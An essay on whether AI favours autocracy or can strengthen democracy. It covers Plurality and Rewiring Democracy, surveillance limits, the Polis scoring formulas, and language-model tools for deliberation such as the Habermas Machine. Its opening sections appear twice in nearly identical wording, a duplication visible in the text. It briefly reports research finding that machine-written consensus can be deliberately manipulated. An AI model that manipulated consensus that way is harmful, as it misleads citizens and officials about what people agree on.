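# The argument of Tang, Weyl, Schneier and Sanders that AI can strengthen democracy

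## Why AI is said to favour autocracy, and how the pluralists reply

Since the late 2010s, writers on politics have argued over whether artificial intelligence (AI) gives autocracies an advantage over democracies. Many think it does, because those who can collect the most data and act on it from a single centre gain the most from AI. Two recent books dispute this. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, and E. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, published *Plurality* in 2024 with dozens of contributors. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, published *Rewiring Democracy* in 2025. All four accept that AI can serve a dictator well, but they argue that its effect depends on how people build and use it, and that democracies can use it to hear their citizens and govern better.

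### The case for an autocratic advantage

The best-known form of the argument comes from the historian Yuval Noah Harari (2018), in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*. He treats democracy and dictatorship as two systems for processing data. A democracy spreads information and decisions over many people and institutions, while a dictatorship concentrates both in one place. Concentrating them worked badly in the twentieth century because nobody at the centre could take in everything fast enough to decide well, and Harari counts this among the reasons the Soviet economy fell so far behind the American one.

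Machine learning, the kind of AI that finds patterns in large amounts of data, removes the bottleneck. It also favours concentrating data in one place, because the software improves with more data. A government that ignores privacy and puts the records of a billion people into one database will get better algorithms than one with partial records on a million. Harari argues that a state that orders everyone to have their DNA sequenced and to share their health data would gain an immense lead in genetics. The old handicap of authoritarian regimes, he writes, "may become their decisive advantage".

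AI also reduces the human labour needed to control a population. The Hong Kong activist Nathan Law (2026), in *China’s AI-Empowered Censorship*, recounts how human reviewers policed the early Chinese internet until there were too many users (1.05 billion by 2023) for them to monitor. Platforms such as WeChat and Weibo then adopted software that scans text and images in real time and can block a message before anyone reads it. One WeChat user sent a colleague a joke about Xi Jinping and immortality, and the colleague never received it. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) describes a feedback loop in which surveillance yields data that speed up AI research, and better AI in turn improves surveillance.

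The political scientist Ian Bremmer updated the argument in a 2025 essay that the Nepali Times carried. Two decades earlier, Bremmer had drawn a J-shaped curve relating a country's openness to its stability. Closed autocracies and mature democracies are both stable, while shocks tend to break the countries in between. Bremmer expects AI to make both very closed and very open societies more fragile at first. Later, as a few actors consolidate control over the best models, Bremmer expects the curve to reverse, making closed societies the most stable. The only way Bremmer sees to avoid this is for decentralised open-source models to win, and the essay cites Taiwanese engineers who are building a civic model on top of China's DeepSeek.

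### What Tang and Weyl concede

Tang and Weyl grant much of this. In *Plurality*'s chapter *A Widening Gulf*, they write that AI has "empowered centralized top-down control" and strengthened authoritarian regimes against democratic countries. Surveillance and large-scale data processing directly help a government censor. AI also helps indirectly by concentrating economic power in a few companies, which leaves fewer targets for a regime that wants to seize control of the economy. They cite the Russian police, who have used facial recognition to identify protesters and detain them afterwards. They even think that autocracies adopt new technology more energetically. In the United Nations' 2022 ranking of digital government, the United Arab Emirates came 13th and Saudi Arabia 31st, just ahead of Canada and well ahead of Italy.

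Tang and Weyl make these concessions to reconcile technologists with defenders of democracy, and they say they will accept each side's grievances "even when they are imperfectly supported by the available evidence". Their agreement with Harari therefore does not prove that AI has shifted the balance towards autocracy.

The pluralists reply that the direction of technology follows investment and policy, and that democracies chose the present direction. Through much of the 1980s, people heralded AI as a coming revolution, but the personal computer defined the decade, and it added to what individuals could do. Public and academic money funded the development of the internet. Since then, most developed democracies have let public research spending fall as a share of national income, while China has raised its own. According to *Plurality*, OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Elon Musk report that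 they first sought government funding and turned to private money after repeated refusals. Microsoft Research's *Plural Technology Collaboratory*, which Weyl founded, likewise complains on its web page that enormous sums now go into making AI more capable, and a small fraction into the institutions that society needs to absorb it.

I think the history supports half of the reply.

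## Why AI is said to favour autocracy, and how the pluralists reply

Since the late 2010s, many writers on politics have argued that artificial intelligence (AI) gives autocracies an advantage over democracies, because it benefits whoever can collect the most data and act on it from a single centre. Two recent books dispute this. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, and E. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, published *Plurality* in 2024 with dozens of contributors from around the world. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, published *Rewiring Democracy* in 2025. All four accept that AI can serve a dictator well, but they hold that the outcome depends on how people build and use it, and that democracies can use it to hear their citizens and govern better.

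### The case for an autocratic advantage

The best-known form of the argument comes from the historian Yuval Noah Harari (2018), in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*. He treats democracy and dictatorship as two systems for processing data. A democracy spreads information and decisions over many people and institutions, while a dictatorship gathers both in one place. In the twentieth century, gathering them was a practical mistake because nobody at the centre could process all the information fast enough to decide well. He counts this among the reasons the Soviet economy fell so far behind the American one.

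Machine learning, the kind of AI that finds patterns in large bodies of data, removes the bottleneck. It also works better when data are concentrated, because the software improves as the data grow. A government that ignores privacy and puts the records of a billion people into one database will get better algorithms than a government with partial records on a million. Harari gives the example of a state that orders everyone to have their DNA sequenced and to share their health data, which would gain an immense lead in genetics. He writes that concentrating information, the old handicap of authoritarian regimes, "may become their decisive advantage".

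AI also reduces the labour a state needs to control its population. The Hong Kong activist Nathan Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, recounts how human reviewers policed the early Chinese internet until there were too many users for them to keep up with (1.05 billion by 2023). Platforms such as WeChat and Weibo adopted software that scans text and images in real time and can block a message before anyone reads it. One WeChat user sent a colleague a joke about Xi Jinping and immortality, and the colleague never received it. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) describes a feedback loop in which surveillance yields data, the data speed up AI research, and better AI improves surveillance.

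The political scientist Ian Bremmer updated the argument in a 2025 essay that the Nepali Times carried. Two decades earlier he had drawn a J-shaped curve relating a country's openness to its stability. Closed autocracies and mature democracies are both stable, while the countries in between sit in the dip, where shocks tend to break them. Bremmer expects AI to change this curve, first by making both very closed and very open societies more fragile. Later, as a few actors consolidate control over the best models, he expects the J to reverse, so that closed societies are the more stable ones. The one way he sees to avoid this is for decentralised open-source models to win, and he points to Taiwanese engineers who are building a civic model on top of DeepSeek, itself a Chinese product.

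### What Tang and Weyl concede, and their reply

Tang and Weyl grant much of this. In *Plurality*'s chapter *A Widening Gulf* they write that AI has "empowered centralized top-down control" and has strengthened authoritarian regimes against democratic countries. Surveillance and large-scale data processing directly help governments censor. AI also helps indirectly by concentrating economic power in a few companies, which leaves a regime that wants to command the economy with fewer companies to seize. They cite the Russian police, who have used facial recognition to identify people who attended a protest and detain them afterwards. They also think that autocracies adopt new technology more energetically than democracies. In the United Nations' 2022 ranking of digital government, the United Arab Emirates came 13th and Saudi Arabia 31st, ahead of Canada at 32nd and Italy at 37th.

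Tang and Weyl want to reconcile technologists with defenders of democracy, and they say they will accept each side's grievances "even when they are imperfectly supported by the available evidence". Their agreement with Harari is therefore not proof that AI now favours autocracy.

The pluralists reply that the direction of technology depends on investment and policy, and that democracies chose the present direction. People predicted an AI revolution through much of the 1980s, but the machine that defined the decade was the personal computer, which extended what individuals could do. The internet grew out of public and academic funding. Since then, most developed democracies have let public research spending fall as a share of national income, while China has raised its own. According to *Plurality*, OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Elon Musk say they first sought government funding and turned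 to private money after repeated refusals. Microsoft Research's *Plural Technology Collaboratory*, which Weyl founded, similarly complains that enormous sums now go into making AI more capable, and only a small fraction into the institutions that society needs to absorb it.

The history shows that computing could have developed differently, but it is much weaker evidence that a parliament can steer it now, when private firms pay for most of it. Tang and Weyl themselves acknowledge that societies whose central actors hold large pools of data and capital seem to pull ahead, which puts pressure on all the others to permit the same concentration. If a democracy redirects its own research budget, that does not change how Beijing spends its budget.

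Tang and Weyl take three visions of the future, and their names, from the computer game *Civilization VI*. Under technocracy, AI makes goods abundant, a small group controls it, and the state shares out the proceeds, usually as a basic income. Under libertarianism, cryptography and markets take over the work of politics. Digital democracy, which they favour, uses networks and software to let far more people take part in decisions. In *Plurality philosophy in an incredibly oversized nutshell* (2024), Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain and a contributor to the book, reports Weyl's view that technocracy risks centralised rule, libertarianism risks conflict, and democracy in its inherited form risks stagnating and losing ground to both.

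Tang and Weyl classify both OpenAI and the Chinese government's official AI plan as technocracy. In their scheme, a country with free elections can therefore be well along the path they associate with central control.

The pluralists call the technology that digital democracy needs "plurality". *Plurality*'s chapter *What is ⿻?* defines it as "technology for collaboration across social difference" and represents it with the symbol of overlapping squares. The definition rests on a view of society as made up of overlapping groups, with each person belonging to many. In this view, differences between groups can lead to conflict, but with the right technology they can drive progress.

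*Plurality*'s chapter *Collaborative Technology and Democracy* expresses the hoped-for gain from collaboration as v(A ∪ B) > v(A) + v(B), where v(A) is the value of what group A achieves alone and v(A ∪ B) is the value of what groups A and B achieve together. The chapter calls this supermodularity, though the term strictly means something stronger, that a newcomer adds more the larger the group already is. A related idea is collective intelligence, the ability of a group to reach better judgements or decisions than its members would reach alone. Neither is guaranteed. Tang and Weyl admit that differences of loyalty and culture often stop people from understanding each other at all, and a quarrelling committee can easily do worse than its best member.

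### The comparative argument

Put as premises, the pluralist case against an autocratic advantage runs as follows.

1. A government needs knowledge that lies scattered among its people: what is going wrong where they live, which remedies would work there, what they would put up with.
2. People disclose that knowledge honestly only where they can speak without fear.
3. Software can now gather and combine what very large numbers of people say, at a cost that governments can bear.
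4. A free society therefore gains more from such software than an unfree one.

Harari would accept the first premise, since his account of Soviet failure rests on it. The disagreement is over whether a ruler can now get the knowledge by watching people instead of asking them. The conclusion compares only what two kinds of society gain from one use of AI, so someone could accept it and still expect autocracies to benefit more from AI overall.

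Tang and Weyl suggest that democracy could win but don't predict that it will. *Plurality* offers the hope that technology and democracy, "properly conceived", can be "powerful and natural allies", and the chapter ends by declaring another path possible. They come closest to a general rule about what makes societies perform well when they cite the economist Oded Galor, who sees a society's ability to harness its diversity cooperatively as perhaps the most basic driver of economic growth. As *Plurality* reports it, that finding concerns diversity and cooperation much more than whether a country holds elections.

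Their main example is Taiwan. In *Plurality*'s chapter *The Life of a Digital Democracy*, they show that it did well on growth, crime and the first year of Covid-19, mostly in comparison with other rich democracies. They add that it will take decades of study to work out what digital democracy contributed. At most, then, the text supports the claim that a democracy that rebuilt its institutions around such tools could do better than it does now, and might then be able to compete with autocracies.

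Schneier and Sanders make even fewer assumptions. They argue that AI adds to the power of whoever uses it, for good or ill, and they are concerned with who will use it inside a democracy. A reader can accept everything they propose for parties and agencies without having a view on whether the United States will outperform China.

### Fear and bad data

Rulers who monitor their people face what political scientists call the dictator's dilemma. They punish dissent to stop opponents from organising, but punishment also teaches people to hide their anger. Rulers need to know about that anger because it can turn a small incident into a revolution. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) applied the dilemma to AI in *Spirals of Delusion*. They expect a loop in which software learns from data distorted by frightened citizens and self-interested officials, and its results reflect the leaders' beliefs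 back at them, with no free press or opposition to object.

That essay argued only that its claim was plausible, as Farrell (2023) admits in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*. For firmer evidence, he points to a test by the political scientist Eddie Yang, who used a Chinese social media company's political-sensitivity model to score ten million Weibo posts. Such a model learns from posts shaped by years of censorship, so it was poorly prepared for what people might say in a crisis. Training it on more posts of the same kind improved it only negligibly. Yang states the general rule in a later conference abstract, *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, writing that more repression leaves less information in the data.

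The test's second result is awkward for the pluralists. When Yang added posts by Chinese-language users of Twitter, who wrote beyond the censors' reach, the model became significantly more accurate. An autocracy can therefore improve its models with data from free countries, where people write more candidly. Yang discusses this dependence in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, and according to the summary on the *Journal of Democracy*'s page *Eddie Yang*, "autocracies have the advantage" in this contest. The same page lists a past affiliation with Weyl's research group, so Yang is unlikely to be hostile to the pluralists. Law thinks foreign data helps only in part, because the slang of Weibo differs from the language used abroad, and cites simulations in which such data did not make up for the bias.

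Yang had run the test by July 2023, on a model built to recognise sensitive posts, so the result may also be out of date. Today's language models, AI systems trained on text that can read, summarise and write it, may recognise a pun or an allusion without having seen thousands of labelled examples. It is uncertain how much they share the older model's blind spots, and Yang's result cannot settle the question.

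Autocracies can ask citizens for their views as well as monitor them. Farrell notes that they run opinion polls that only officials see and keep petition systems open. A language model can sort petitions in Beijing as easily as in Taipei. A ruler can therefore get much of what, according to premise 2, only free societies have, at least for complaints that don't concern the ruler, such as those about potholes or unpaid wages. A reader who replied to Farrell's post went further, asking why the Chinese Communist Party should need good opinion data now when it has governed since 1949 on reports from local officials and informants.

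One answer is that officials have reasons to lie too. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, describe a 2022 bank scandal in Henan province, where local officials reportedly switched depositors' Covid health codes to red to stop them travelling to a protest. Anyone in Beijing who relied on those codes would have seen infections instead of a run on the banks. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* adds a reason unrelated to software. In its model, repression raises the stakes of losing power, so the dictator picks loyal subordinates over competent ones, and bad decisions become more likely. Better data would not fix this, because the ruler has dismissed the people able to interpret them.

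Freedom to speak does not guarantee good data either. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* argues that AI-generated clips, built to spread, are crowding out substantive discussion in the places where citizens talk. Under Premise 2, people disclose their views honestly only if they are safe. Even then, a democracy has to separate what people think from what bots and the loudest accounts produce. Tools such as Polis, software that shows where opposed groups agree, are meant to help with this.

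The dilemma also has a limit, because fear distorts what people say far more than it distorts a genome or a face. The dilemma therefore doesn't weaken Harari's DNA example. It also doesn't apply to much of policing, where the evidence is against the pluralists. ScienceBlog's *MIT Study Reveals How AI Helps China’s Authoritarian Regime Stay in Control* reports on work by the economist Martin Beraja and three colleagues, who found that AI entrenches the Chinese regime and that the regime's spending on political control stimulates further innovation at the frontier. They call the result an "AI-tocracy", and their data support the feedback loop described in the 2021 theory.

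### Surveillance, computing power and force

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that surveillance software is good at confirming the identity of someone the police already suspect, but much worse at picking unknown dissidents out of a whole population, because dissidents are rare. Suppose that ten people in a million are real threats and that the software classifies 99 per cent of people correctly. It will catch nine or ten of the threats and flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one alarm in a thousand is genuine. The regime makes enemies if it acts on every alarm, but raising the threshold means missing opponents.

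Their claim that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic is too strong. Software that wrongly flagged one innocent person in 100,000 would raise about ten false alarms in the same million, which any police force could handle. Their better point is that people adapt. Once citizens know which words or movements attract attention, they change their slang and leave their phones at home, while the software is still set to detect their old behaviour. In the protests of November 2022 against China's Covid lockdowns, demonstrators held up blank sheets of paper, which had no words for a text filter to detect.

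Those protests preceded the sudden end of most restrictions that December, so the Chinese government did receive feedback, but late and through street protests. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, report that recorded incidents of dissent in China have kept rising as digital control has deepened. They concede that surveillance may be preventing other protests that nobody can count. Their finding about countries only part of the way to autocracy is more worrying. China built its system over decades on top of neighbourhood committees and local police. A government without any of that can now buy facial recognition and content filters as a package, and they judge that AI helps such governments more than it hinders them.

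Better listening might offset surveillance in the long run, if governments that hear complaints early make fewer large mistakes. Premises 1 to 4 do not establish even this, because they leave out the need for someone in office to act on the complaints the software collects. Listening does very little against force, because a government willing to kill its people in large numbers can stay in power while knowing very little about them. Iran put up AI-driven cameras to catch women who defied the dress code, but the cameras failed to stop the defiance or the mass protests of January 2026. Anastasopoulos and Lian rightly treat this as a failure of the technology. But the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, with a death toll that may have passed thirty thousand.

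Computing power raises a different problem because companies in democracies often own it. In the Nepali Times essay, Bremmer expects AI to push the United States towards rule by a small group of technology owners, with no foreign autocrat involved. Listening to citizens better does not by itself give them a say over who owns the computing power.

### Small systems under local control

Tang and Green address the question of who owns AI in *6-Pack of Care*, a recent project at the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI. They propose many small systems, each of which a community can "own, inspect, correct, and switch off", instead of one powerful system for everyone. They call this approach Civic AI and each system a Kami, after the idea of a spirit that belongs to one place. A neighbourhood, school or union would run its own Kami, on a laptop if necessary, to collect members' views, record their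 decisions and help carry them out.

The design follows six principles drawn from the philosophy of care. Four of them form a cycle. The people who run the system notice what those closest to a problem see, make someone accountable for dealing with it, check that the remedy works, and let the people affected contest the result, which starts the cycle again. The fifth extends the cycle across organisations, and the sixth keeps every system local and ready to close down. Tang and Green say that any of their principles that does not change who can object or who must answer is "decoration".

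In a Japanese television interview in September 2026, Tang gave a practical reason for keeping AI systems small (SayIt, *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary*, 2026). AI improves from month to month, and society's ability to check it for damage does not keep up. People can check a model that only predicts how proteins fold, because they know what it is for. A model that can do anything, and whose users are unsure what they want from it, is the hardest to check. Tang would let safe uses such as translation accelerate and move computing power from poorly understood areas to those known to be safe.

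The proposal addresses a different part of Harari's argument than the comparative argument does. If the danger lies in gathering everyone's data in one place, a community can avoid it by keeping its own data and its own off switch, even if it processes the data less well than a central system would. Tang and Green write that people with tools, under the right institutions, produce a collective intelligence that no central optimiser can "legitimately" replace. The word "legitimately" makes this a claim about rightful authority rather than performance, so an autocrat with better algorithms would not refute it.

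They also acknowledge that Civic AI is limited to governing the places where people already use AI, such as care homes, classrooms and councils. It does not solve the problem of controlling the most advanced models from within, and local scope alone does not prove that a community is in control. Tang also wants the large data centres' computing power moved to safer work, but a Kami on a laptop gives its owners no means to do that. A government or the companies themselves would have to do it.

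## How Polis finds agreement among people who disagree

The comparative argument assumes that software can combine what very large numbers of people say into something a government can use. Tang and Weyl's main example is Polis, an open-source program begun in 2012 and now maintained by a US nonprofit. Polis looks for bridging statements, which win support from groups that otherwise disagree. It finds them by applying decades-old statistical methods to votes alone. Because it doesn't process the words, it works in any language.

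### From votes to opinion groups

An organiser starts with an open question, such as "What problems are you facing?", and usually adds a few statements so the first participants have something to vote on. Participants can then write their own short statements, ideally with one idea in each. The software shows them other people's statements one at a time, and they choose agree, disagree or pass. They can't reply to a statement, but if they dislike it they can vote against it or write a better one. The developers, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), explain in *Polis* that leaving out reply threads makes it harder for individuals to drag a conversation off topic.

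Polis puts the votes into a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An agree counts as +1, a disagree as −1 and a pass as 0. Most cells in a big conversation stay empty, because there may be thousands of statements while most people vote on fewer than 100. The developers put the empty share in such cases at over 90 per cent in *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (Small, Vendrov and colleagues, 2023). Polis fills each empty cell with the average of the votes that statement received. It drops anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements.

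A weighted lottery decides which statement a participant sees next. The weight of a statement is

[P(agree) × (1 − P(pass)) × (1 + E) × (1 + 2^(3 − N/5))]²

where the two probabilities come from the votes so far, N is the number of those votes, and E measures how far from the centre of opinion a vote on that statement alone would place a person. The lottery therefore favours statements that people support, seldom pass on, and that help to tell participants apart. The last factor gives new statements a chance. It is 9 for a statement with no votes, 2 after fifteen votes, and close to 1 after that.

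Polis then turns the table into a two-dimensional map. If there are 100 statements, each participant is a point in a space of 100 dimensions. Principal components analysis finds the directions along which participants differ most, and Polis keeps the first two, so that people who voted alike appear near each other. The filled-in averages pull anyone with few votes towards the centre. To correct for this, Polis multiplies each person's distance from the centre by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number that person voted on. For someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements, this doubles the distance.

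Next, a method called K-means divides the map into clusters. It places a chosen number of centres on the map, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of the people assigned to it, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing. Polis tries two, three, four and five clusters and keeps the number that produces the most compact and well-separated groups. These opinion groups come entirely from voting patterns, so nobody has to state a party, age or religion.

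The software describes an opinion group using the statements that best distinguish it from other participants. For each statement, it estimates how likely a member of the group is to agree and divides that by the likelihood for everyone else. If 80 per cent of the group agrees and 20 per cent of the others do, the ratio is about 4. A statistical test reduces the weight of ratios based on few votes.

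### The score for bridging statements

Statements that distinguish opinion groups show where people differ. To find agreement across groups, Polis scores each statement by calculating (agrees + 1)/(votes + 2) for each group and multiplying the results. The added 1 and 2 set each group's estimated rate of agreement at one half before anyone votes and stop a couple of early votes from pushing it to 0 or 1.

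Suppose that group A has 80 voters and group B has 20, and that everyone votes on two statements.

| Statement | Agrees in A | Agrees in B | Overall support | Polis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80% | 77/82 × 5/22 ≈ 0.21 |
| Y | 60 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 75% | 61/82 × 16/22 ≈ 0.54 |

Polis ranks Y first, whereas a majority count ranks X first. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* describes this as protection against the tyranny of the majority, because one small group united against a statement can keep that statement's score low even if everyone else supports it.

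The formula can favour a statement whose support is uneven across groups. Suppose a third statement, Z, wins 55 voters in A and all 20 in B. Its overall support is 75 per cent, the same as Y's, but its score of about 0.65 beats Y's, even though Y has the same approval rate in both groups. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, prove that for a given level of overall support, and leaving aside the added 1 and 2, the product is highest when the number of supporters from each of two groups is as equal as possible. This gives each member of a small group extra weight. A rival platform, Remesh, uses the lowest approval rate in any group, and would put Y (75 per cent) ahead of Z (69 per cent in group A). Both rules are reasonable readings of "agreement across groups", so choosing between them is partly a political decision.

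Community Notes, the system that adds context to misleading posts on X, pursues the same aim without dividing people into groups. Users write notes and rate each other's as helpful or unhelpful. As Plurality's *Augmented Deliberation* explains, the software places every rater on a single line of opinion, which in practice usually matches the left–right divide. It then splits each note's support into a part that comes from raters favoring their own side and a part that doesn't depend on position. X shows the note only if the second part is high enough. A note that one side likes and the other dislikes therefore stays hidden, however many people on the first side rate it. The weakness is that one line has to represent every dispute on the platform, including those that have little to do with left and right.

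### What language models add

Polis produces a map and ranked lists of statements, which a mayor can't easily use. Its developers say a successful conversation takes dozens of hours of human analysis. In 2023, they and researchers at Anthropic tested whether the company's language model, Claude, could do some of this work, using a 2018 conversation about how to improve the town of Bowling Green, Kentucky. Claude sorted the statements into topics that matched the developers' own analysis, and its summaries broadly matched it too. In one summary, though, Claude wrote that a group "mostly disagreed with comments related to the opioid crisis" without making clear which side the group was on. The developers also proposed using language models to help moderators, who remove abusive, irrelevant and duplicate statements.

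This kind of help matters for what Tang and Weyl call broad listening. The term, the reverse of broadcasting, means using software to take in and summarise the views of very many people. *Plurality* cites Talk to the City, a project that replaces a list of a group's statements with an AI agent that readers can question about the group's views. An official could learn more from the agent than from a chart, but would also depend more on the model's interpretation of people who aren't present. For this reason, Small and colleagues want participants to check the summaries.

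Claude also drafted new statements that both groups in Bowling Green might accept. One began "There is always room for improvement", and another praised parks, roads and transit. The developers thought the drafts resembled real consensus statements but never put them to a live vote.

Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested AI-drafted statements of common ground on people and published the results in 2024. They called their system the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026), which reused the data, describes British participants in groups of four or five who rated statements from 1 to 7 on questions such as whether to raise the minimum wage. Each person first wrote a private opinion. One language model drafted a set of candidate group statements,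 for example 32, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. A ranked-voting rule picked the winner from those predictions. Members then criticised the winning statement, and the machine revised it. A round on one question took about 15 minutes.

Participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those written by human mediators, and the machine wrote its statements in seconds while the mediators took minutes. The groups also ended less divided than they began. When the team removed parts of the system to see which mattered, they found that the simulated election contributed more than the drafting model. The first drafts weighted majority and minority views by how many people held them, and the revised drafts gave minority views somewhat more weight than that.

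In 2025, the system's builders said that AI mediation might ease the old trade-off between mass participation, equality and serious discussion, but that much work remained. The predicted rankings may be less accurate for people who write non-standard English, and a fair voting rule can't correct rankings the model has predicted wrongly. People may also have reason to distrust a statement if they can't see how the model produced it. The builders left the gathering of opinions outside the system, so it doesn't address who takes part. Its success in groups of five is only indirect evidence that it would work with a hundred thousand people.

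The Polis developers found that a language model's predictions of participants' votes were almost perfectly calibrated. When it gave a 90 per cent chance of agreement, participants agreed about 90 per cent of the time. They see the predictions as a way to fill in missing votes, but reject using them to replace participants.

*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) offers evidence for that caution. The study used language models to replay 100 human group discussions of a logic puzzle about which cards would test a rule. Each model started from one real participant's first answer. In the 45 groups where every person had spoken, 51 per cent of the human groups reached full agreement, compared with 85 per cent of the model groups in chat mode and 96 per cent in reasoning mode. A second comparison, using the answers people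 actually submitted in 98 groups, found almost the same gaps between human and model groups, at 34 and 44 percentage points.

Most of the runs used one Chinese model, though a model from another family also agreed too often. The direction of the error may depend on the task, since Shao also reports too little agreement on a subjective question, so a government couldn't correct a simulated consultation by subtracting 40 points from the result. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, found that machine-written consensus can also be deliberately manipulated.

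### Missing people, missing votes and unstable groups

About 2,000 of Bowling Green's 65,000 residents, or 3 per cent, took part in the 2018 conversation. The developers call this remarkably high for this kind of exercise, where 0.1 to 0.3 per cent would be typical. People who volunteer to discuss local policy online may differ from their neighbours in many ways. Organisers can advertise to under-represented groups, but recruiting more volunteers does not remove this self-selection.

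The score gives some protection against self-selection because it multiplies rates of agreement, so it matters fairly little whether a camp supplies 20 or 60 per cent of the participants. But enough of the camp's members must take part for the software to detect it as a group, and people who stay away have no veto. An organised faction could also use the veto if its members agreed to vote alike. A citizens' assembly deals with self-selection more directly, because its members are chosen by lot to reflect the population. Austria used Polis as part of its national assembly on climate policy.

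Missing votes are a harder problem for the algorithm. Blair and colleagues tested it on surveys from the French presidential elections of 2002 and 2007, in which voters had marked every candidate they approved of. They deleted some of the votes, recalculated the scores and compared the new ranking with the one from the full data. Polis's ranking became noticeably less reliable once fewer than half the votes remained. When they deleted votes in the pattern that Polis's lottery would produce and few votes were left, the ranking tended to be the reverse of the one from the full data. The median public Polis dataset in the collection they used contains 15.5 per cent of the possible votes.

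This test is probably harsher than real use. The ballots had 16 and 12 candidates, so a voter who keeps 15 per cent of their votes has about two left, far below the seven that Polis requires. In a conversation with 500 statements, the same percentage would leave 75. But votes per person in small conversations come close to the minimum. In a Seattle discussion of a $15 minimum wage, the average participant voted on eight or nine of the 54 statements. The developers call their handling of missing data "somewhat ad hoc". They also note that early participants don't see later statements unless they come back.

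Even with complete data, the result depends on how the software divides people into groups. In the 2007 survey, 47 per cent of voters, from across the spectrum, approved of the centrist François Bayrou, but he ranked 11th of 12 on Polis's score. In the 2002 survey, the score produced a sensible winner. The Computational Democracy Project accepts that the score can vary significantly with the groups chosen.

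The groups Polis identifies may also be more sharply divided than participants' opinions. Moats and Tseng, in *Sorting a Public*, re-examined the data from Taiwan's 2015 consultation on Uber and saw a single spectrum with two poles, which the algorithm had split into pro-Uber and anti-Uber groups. The comments suggested more nuanced positions. By the developers' own figures, the map's two dimensions captured only about 28 per cent of the variation in votes, so it left out much of what participants disagreed about.

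Blair and colleagues propose a score that needs no fixed groups. To score a statement x, their method takes each other statement y and splits the participants into those who approve of y and those who don't. The score for that split is 4w(1 − w)a₁a₂, where w is the share of participants who approve of y, and a₁ and a₂ are the shares of each side who approve of x. The final score is the average over every y. It is high when the supporters of x disagree with each other about many other things. In the earlier example, the split between groups A and B gives statement X a score of 0.12 and statement Y a score of 0.36, the same order as in Polis. In the French tests, this score stayed stable when most votes were missing.

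Even with a better formula, someone still has to choose what to measure. In the Seattle conversation, the statement that ranked first under Polis's score was a worry that higher prices would keep customers away. Under the new score, it was a statement calling the wage a good if imperfect start on inequality, and under a third measure, it was one saying that no business should pay less than a livable wage. An official who saw only the top result would get a different idea of what Seattle agreed on from each measure.

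### What the agreement is worth

Connor (2026) argues in *Computing consensus* that Polis produces "illusions of consensus", because people vote on isolated statements of up to 140 characters and never work out a shared position. Connor reports that a Dutch civic association gave up Polis after one trial. Its leader, Rogier de la Rive Box, saw no connection between the statements that the software had identified as consensus. Connor's evidence consists mainly of media coverage and the developers' public remarks, so it is weak evidence of how participants generally experience Polis.

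The objection is logically sound, however. If four statements each have 75 per cent support, it is possible that nobody supports all four, because a different quarter of the participants may reject each. A list of popular statements therefore isn't a programme that anyone has agreed to. The developers' best reply is that the map is meant to feed into later stages, where people can discuss how the statements fit together. Connor also charges that the method hides political conflict. Plurality answers that a position with varied supporters will also have varied opponents, who may organise around a new and more productive dispute. They would have to organise outside Polis, which doesn't let participants talk to each other.

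Another worry is that statements win broad support by being too vague to offend anyone. To test this, Dong and colleagues had a language model play people with different interests and judge whether each statement would allow various concrete cases. They rated a statement as more ambiguous the more these simulated judges disagreed. Across four Polis conversations, they found no significant link between ambiguity and support from both opinion groups. In the Habermas Machine data, more ambiguous statements had fewer people strongly agreeing and more who agreed slightly or were neutral, while the share who disagreed barely changed.

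The result is encouraging for bridging, but preliminary. The simulated judges matched human ones only moderately (a rank correlation of 0.48), on a single set of 20 policies about campus speech. Bakker also worked on both this study and the Habermas Machine. In addition, the study measured ambiguity, but a clear statement can still be bland. For example, "The city should repair broken street lights" is clear, but agreeing on it would not settle any of the town's disputes.

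People can also agree on a wrong answer. Of the 100 human groups in Shao's puzzle, 11 agreed on the correct cards and 13 agreed on wrong ones. When Shao reworded the puzzle so that the models couldn't rely on a familiar answer, the reasoning-mode groups agreed almost every time, and 74 per cent of all groups settled on a wrong answer. Most political questions have no single correct answer, but many depend on facts, such as whether a rent cap would reduce the supply of housing. If renters and landlords both believe that it wouldn't, Polis will give that statement a high score whether or not it is true. A note on X can also please both sides and be false. For collective intelligence, participants need evidence as well as a way to find where they agree.

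## How online consultation shaped law in Taiwan, and where it failed

Taiwan's use of Polis in lawmaking grew out of a protest. In March 2014, students and activists occupied the legislature to stop President Ma Ying-jeou's government from pushing through a trade agreement with China. The occupation, known as the Sunflower Movement, ended after about three weeks, when the speaker accepted the protesters' demand for a review process. Volunteers from g0v (pronounced "gov zero"), a community of civic hackers, had broadcast and documented it. Ma's approval rating was 9 per cent, and Tang recalls in an interview published by archive.tw (2025) that anything with more legitimacy than that met little resistance. A cabinet minister, Jaclyn Tsai, began attending g0v's hackathons and invited two of its members, including Tang, into her office as "reverse mentors".

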